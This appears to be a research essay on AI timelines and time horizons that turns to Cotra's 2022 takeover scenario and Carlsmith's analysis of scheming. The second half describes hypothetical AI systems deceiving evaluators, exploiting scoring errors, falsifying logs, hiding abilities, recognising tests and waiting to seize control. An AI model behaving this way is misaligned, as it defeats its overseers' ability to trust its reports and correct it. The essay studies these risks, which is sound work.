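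Cotra's new guess was that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. Reaching that from 12 hours in February requires a doubling about every three and a quarter months. She thought agents had already passed 100 hours on very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise found in 2026 that horizons are far longer on software tasks that are easy to check.

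In the same post, on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggested that the idea of a time horizon might break down at that length. It is nearly impossible to split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month of programming is easier to divide, and teams almost always divide projects that take years of labour. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing the others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

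This matters for H as well as for time horizons. If projects lasting years consist mostly of pieces lasting weeks, a model may never need to train on a year-long sample, though it still has to learn to choose the pieces.

### Why longer training tasks have not slowed progress

Developers have been moving from short training tasks to long ones, which should have slowed progress if the compute required rises in proportion to task length. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this puzzle in 2026. It is harder to explain given the low information yield that Toby Ord calculated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. If an attempt becomes ten times longer and still ends in one pass or fail, each token yields about a tenth as much information.

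A task's length for a person may be a poor guide to its length for a model. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. If one task takes a person ten times as long as another, a model's training attempt at it may therefore be much less than ten times as long.

Another is that models start each new task length with a reasonable chance of success. The experiments with curricula showed that training on long tasks becomes hopeless mainly when the model almost never succeeds. A model that has become reliable on one-hour tasks will complete some four-hour tasks, and training can build on those successes.

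A less optimistic answer is that reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it very quickly for a few years. Each long task might then require as much training compute as Cotra's formula implies, with the rapid expansion hiding this. On this view, progress should slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training compute and can grow only as fast as the total. METR's November results do not show such a slowdown on checkable tasks, but it may be too early to see one.

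### Skills that checkable tasks may not teach

Patel has also argued that models cannot learn on the job. An employee becomes more useful over months by learning how a particular company works and what has gone wrong before. In 2020 Cotra thought that similarly efficient learning might require long-horizon training, but in 2022 she decided that the first transformative models could do without such learning. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes the related objection that some skills can be learned only through practice in the real world, where more compute does not make feedback arrive faster.

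METR's main task suite provides little evidence about either kind of skill. The tasks are self-contained, and the human times measure how long they take someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software tasks, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. Those shorter horizons grew exponentially too, so the difference may be a delay rather than a permanent limit.

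Data from inside AI companies point to a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Some gap is expected because real research is messier than a benchmark, but a widening gap suggests that gains on checkable tasks carry over only partly to real research.

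In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project attributed AI's weakness on long tasks to companies' reliance on short training tasks. How much this weakness matters depends on how long a task an AI must handle before it can take over AI research. The group's forecasters have found that length hard to estimate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary to automate coding from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered it unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to that milestone, and they began to prefer forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

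### Long training tasks and faster compute growth

Rising time horizons don't show that short-horizon training is enough to produce long-horizon skills, because frontier developers now train on long tasks too. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, and that developers use such environments extensively. Some of the improvement on hour-long and day-long tasks may therefore come from practice at those lengths. To isolate the effect of short-horizon training, someone would have to train a frontier model without any long tasks and compare it with one trained on them.

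The second confound is the growth of effective compute, which is the compute available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If transformative AI arrives well before 2050, Cotra's 2020 forecast will have been too late, possibly because her values for H were too high. But she also underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it has grown 10.7-fold. Over six years the difference compounds to a factor of almost 700, nearly as large as the gap between neighbouring horizon bands. In 2025 John Crox put the observed growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, and its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. A forecaster can therefore explain most of the error without changing H.

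Astral Codex Ten goes too far in the other direction when it argues that METR's results rule out the anchor based on seconds. It reasons that AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and have not become transformative. But Cotra's anchor concerns feedback during training, not the length of task a model can complete. The anchor also assumed a training run of about 10^31 FLOP, so the fact that much smaller runs have not produced transformative AI is no evidence against it.

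### Timelines at the end of 2026

The latest forecasts rely less on task length and more on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason for the latest change. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

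If the estimate is right, AI research has sped up before models have learned on the job to critics' satisfaction, as Cotra expected in 2022. The estimate also weakens the objection that limited compute would prevent such a speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the doubling as evidence against the strongest versions of this objection, but thought a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

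On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, fitted to METR's estimate of AI's current contribution, gave a median of February 2027.

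Cotra was more cautious in her March post, giving a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, though she thought it much more likely within three or five years. She wrote that full automation would still require surprising progress in research judgement and creativity, but that for the first time she could see no solid trend that would rule it out in the near future.

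## Cotra's 2022 takeover scenario and what training length means for risk

In *Without specific countermeasures* (July 2022), published shortly before her revised timelines, Cotra argued that the most straightforward way of building transformative AI would probably end in a takeover, with AI systems seizing control from humanity, perhaps violently. The length of training tasks matters to this argument as well as to her forecasts, because it may affect how far into the future a model's goals reach.

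### Three assumptions

Cotra imagined developers training one large neural network on many hard tasks, such as writing software, playing games and forecasting, by reinforcement learning from human judgements and other scores. She called this human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT. It combines techniques that developers already used in 2022 and applies them to bigger models and harder tasks. She thought a takeover more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

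- Racing forward: companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- HFDT scales far: with larger models and harder tasks, HFDT eventually produces models that can advance frontier science on their own.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard to make models behave well from day to day, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

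"More likely than not" is therefore not her estimate of the chance of a takeover. She adopted the first and third assumptions to see what would happen without special precautions, and said she was not claiming they were true. She considered the second plausible enough to explore but did not defend it. She also simplified the story by having a company train a single model from scratch and release it into a world that AI has not yet changed much. She herself expected slower progress, with more specialised models that learn from years of use.

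### Training the model

In the story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do research using an ordinary computer. Alex receives images of the screen and chooses keystrokes. It first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do in the same situation.

Alex then goes through reinforcement learning, which is divided into episodes. The training algorithm adjusts Alex to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards up to the end of the current episode. Some rewards come quickly, such as a score for code that runs efficiently and has no obvious bugs. Others may take much longer, such as a reward for business advice, which can depend partly on how things go for the people who follow it. Cotra did not say how long the episodes last, although the risk from a model that seeks reward depends heavily on their length.

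She then assumed that this training makes Alex good at devising creative plans for long-term goals. Magma would not be satisfied with less, and she expected the curriculum to include many tasks designed to promote long-range planning. Because the scenario assumes long-horizon competence, it is not evidence about whether short-horizon training can produce it. If HFDT could not teach that competence at a cost Magma could afford, the second assumption would be false and the scenario would not proceed.

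### From the training game to a takeover

Alex would also come to understand its own situation, because it reads about machine learning, helps carry out AI research and constantly receives feedback from people. Cotra compared it to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades, though she thought Alex would probably understand its incentives in more detail than the student does.

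Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so honesty sometimes earns less reward than deception. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. A modern Alex might earn reward by making a supply chain visibly more efficient from day to day while leaving it vulnerable to rare shortages that evaluators don't notice. Cotra used "playing the training game" to mean doing whatever earns reward, including appearing safe, and knowingly disregarding the trainers' intentions when they conflict with earning reward.

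More careful evaluators and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour would remove many opportunities for deception, but a model that watches for the remaining ones would still get more reward than an honest model. Even if Magma removed every opportunity, the honest model would only do equally well.

In the laboratory this does limited harm. Students, advertisers and politicians behave in similar ways. But after Magma releases hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex, the copies improve chips and AI software, so Magma can run more and better copies. People can no longer follow the details, and they base rewards on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. Eventually, Cotra argued, the copies could gain more by seizing control than by continuing to please people. If Magma caught and penalised an early attempt, this might mainly teach Alex to wait for a better chance.

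### Goals that outlast an episode

A system can have long-horizon skills while caring only about short-term outcomes. An architect may know how a building will age over a century and care only about finishing the drawings by Friday. Likewise, a model can learn from books how companies and wars develop over decades, even though pretraining scores every prediction immediately.

Cotra argued that Alex would try to take over whether it wanted reward or had other motives. If a model that wants reward cares only about reward in the current episode, as its training objective suggests, it gains from a takeover only if the takeover brings it reward before the episode ends. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a takeover that will not be feasible for at least six months. Such a model, if its episodes are shorter than that, has no reason to help prepare the takeover and might even report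 other AIs that were preparing one, if reporting them earned reward.

Short episodes give less protection once a takeover is quick and easy, as it might be late in Cotra's story. But the copies of Alex that prepared for the takeover months earlier would have gained nothing from it. For a model that wants reward, her argument therefore depends on long episodes, a takeover that requires little preparation, or a broader desire for reward than the training objective implies. Cotra seems to have had the broader desire in mind, since she wrote that Alex could keep its rewards high indefinitely.

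She also suggested that Alex might, for example, care about the number recorded for an episode in Magma's datacentre, and would then want to stop anyone from changing it later. Carlsmith points out that this goal has no time limit, because someone could always edit the record. Developers make the goal more likely if they change rewards after an episode is over. Magma does this in Cotra's story when it responds to bad behaviour by searching Alex's past actions and penalising what it finds. This obvious safety measure could therefore lengthen the model's goal horizon.

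Alex might have other motives, such as drives to understand the world or to finish tasks efficiently. Cotra compared Alex to humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive success but who ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. She argued that almost any such motives would be better served if people did not control Alex. Here too, the argument works only if at least some of Alex's goals extend beyond the episode. Decades of freedom would help satisfy a desire to understand as much of the universe as possible, but not a desire to finish today's task quickly.

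Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, examined where such goals might come from. One possibility is that goals have no time limit unless training adds one. Suppose a model learns to collect gold coins and never has to choose between coins now and coins in a later episode. The goal of getting coins in this episode and the goal of getting coins over all time lead to the same reward, so training may produce either. Once the model understands its situation, the second goal gives it a reason to perform well, avoid modification and pursue coins more freely later. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later.

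Training could also create long-term goals because they motivate a model to score well. One difficulty is that training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step towards scheming would have to improve the score. Training also penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward in the current episode.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat better than humans, and trained with standard methods on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He called this a gut estimate. He also suggested that training on shorter tasks might be a fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

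### Short feedback and long-term goals

Shortening tasks may not be enough, because what developers call an episode may differ from the period over which training encourages a model to plan. Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, the agent should take the single point. In 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method took it. But some agents trained with Q-learning, another common method, chose to benefit the next day's agent about 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later days. Developers who want a short goal horizon therefore have to check what their algorithm actually rewards.

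Training on month-long episodes doesn't directly encourage a model to care about the next century. Carlsmith still suspected that such a model would be somewhat more likely to develop goals beyond the episode, because it would have more practice at thinking about distant consequences. He said that part of this was an intuition he could not justify.

He was also concerned about developers using short episodes to teach long-term goals. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year for each piece of feedback, but it can reward actions that an evaluator expects to be profitable. Cotra used this shortcut, among others, in 2020 to argue for a short effective horizon length. If the evaluator judges well, the model may get the most reward by really pursuing next year's profit, and it then has a goal that outlasts the episode; otherwise it may learn only to impress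 the evaluator.

Evaluators' predictions also leave more room for error than real outcomes. An evaluator may see that a plan will probably make money in three years but miss the harm it will do to others, so a model that would cause the harm can score as well as one that would avoid it. A low value of H therefore does not guarantee a short goal horizon, and training on evaluators' predictions, which is one way to reduce the training needed for long-horizon competence, may produce long-term goals.

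### Whether short-term systems can compete

Even if some AI systems have dangerous long-term goals, people with safer systems might be able to resist them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that long-term AI would have to defeat humans already helped by powerful short-term AI. They compared a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubted that the AI-run firm would have a decisive advantage.

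Barak and Edelman's main reason was that intelligence helps less as plans get longer. Complex weather models are much better than simple ones over a few days, but the advantage disappears at longer ranges because the weather becomes unpredictable. They expected business and politics to be similar. They also cited cognitive tests from the Swedish army, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2 above it. They reasoned that companies would choose leaders from the very top of the range if processing information quickly were the key to leadership.

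Their second argument was that success on long tasks would be too rare to learn from, a problem that later experiments confirmed. They therefore expected powerful systems to be trained on short-term objectives, and saw no reason for such systems to develop long-term goals consistently. For example, a model that writes code and also the tests for its future code could write one faulty test, accepting a low score now to get high scores later. They thought it would not do so, because its training maximises the score on each task separately. The Q-learning result shows that this depends on the algorithm.

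Barak and Edelman used "short-term" broadly. Designing a bridge and writing software both count, because someone can judge the product on its merits without waiting years. A model could complete month-long programming projects and still be a short-term system in their sense.

One critic called the evidence about chief executives the weakest part of the essay. Experience and other abilities also affect who gets the job, and the high pay of chief executives suggests that ability matters a good deal. The comparison with weather is also limited because a planner can revise its plan as events unfold, rather than having to foresee ten years at once. A small advantage at each revision could add up.

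The critic's main objection was that short-term training can produce long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company rewards a coding model for how well its software appears to work in the first hour. The model may learn to falsify logs or hide complaints. If the company discovers this weeks later and trains the model on those cases, the model may stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover. The second outcome requires the model to have a goal that depends on what people find out long after the task. Selection can have the same effect. If 95% of systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it benefits them immediately, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now, removing the systems that tamper leaves only those with long-term goals.

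The critic guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem with the training methods of the time. A defender of the essay replied that companies would notice, because a model that hides its failures mainly harms the company using it. The critic expected many companies to use further training to remove the visible failures without fixing the cause.

### Many short-horizon systems and one long plan

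Several models could make a long plan together without any one of them being a long-horizon planner. Cotra mentioned Eric Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, in which many models share the planning and none can plan well alone outside a narrow area. One model might propose strategies, another might divide the chosen strategy into tasks, and others might carry out the tasks or check the results. She set this possibility aside because she expected HFDT to produce models that could plan across a wide range of subjects on their own.

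Such a collection could carry out a plan lasting years even if each model pursued only the reward for its current piece. The long-term goal would come from whoever chose the strategy and set the rewards. If that is a company, its staff can inspect each step, but the strategy may still cause harm if nobody understands it as a whole. If it is an AI with long-term goals of its own, the short-horizon models might help it without sharing those goals, as a contractor can build a weapon part without knowing the part's purpose.

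Without someone to coordinate them, short-horizon models are less likely to prepare a takeover together, because most of the early work would bring them no reward. They could still weaken human control without planning to. If thousands of models each hide today's mistakes from their supervisors, people may lose track of what their systems are doing.

Carlsmith thought developers might well build long-term agents from separately trained parts, since training a single model on year-long tasks takes so long. Such agents would fall outside his definition of a schemer unless the developers also trained the parts together, but they could behave in some of the same ways. Testing each part separately would not show how the whole system pursues a goal.

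### More help with safety, but less time

Short-horizon systems could do a lot of useful safety research. Carlsmith lists writing papers, running short experiments, finding bugs and attacking security systems to expose weaknesses. People can check much of this work soon after it is done, so a model that wants only reward for the current task has little reason to hold back on it. A schemer, by contrast, might hide its abilities or leave a flaw in the code for later use. A reward-seeker may still produce research that looks better than it is, but it has no reason to plant flaws that would help a future takeover.

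Short-term systems might even help with long-term plans that people could not devise themselves. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within about a year. An AI suggests one step at a time, aiming only for the immediate reward for that suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the money. This fails when the person cannot tell good steps from bad ones. Companies might also prefer to train an AI on the long-term goal directly if that works better.

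In her 2022 timelines update, Cotra raised the possibility that limited systems working over short timescales could help people make very fast progress on alignment in the few months or the year before AI becomes capable of taking over. But if short-horizon training is enough for transformative AI, that AI also arrives sooner, and people have less time to develop safety methods and agree on rules. The period Cotra hoped for might also be very short, because it depends on a gap between AI that can do useful research and AI that can plan a takeover. The more easily skills from short tasks extend to long ones, the smaller that gap becomes. If the gap is small, the models doing the safety research would already be capable planners, and safety would depend on their goals and on how well people controlled them.

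### What gaming and test awareness can show

Cotra expected evidence about her premises to remain ambiguous. If researchers train away bad behaviour in one safety test and it does not return in the next, the training may have worked, or the model may have learned to recognise tests. A capable model could wait for a sign that researchers cannot feasibly fake, such as someone factoring an extremely large number, before misbehaving.

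A model that recognises tests has some of the understanding Cotra assumed, and one that knowingly exploits scoring errors is playing the training game. Neither behaviour shows that the model has long-term goals, because a model that cares only about its current reward has reason to do both. Quietly doing poor work doesn't show long-term goals either, because a schemer might do it to protect a future plan, but another model might do it because it objects to its current task.

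Carlsmith suggests truthfully telling a model that it will receive reward for misbehaving, and seeing whether it misbehaves. A model that wants only reward in the current episode should do so if it believes the offer. A schemer might refuse because it could lose more later by revealing its motives, but an honest model might refuse too. Researchers could test goal horizon more directly by letting the model give up some reward now for a benefit that arrives after the episode ends, and varying the delay. A model that suspected a test could still conceal its preference.
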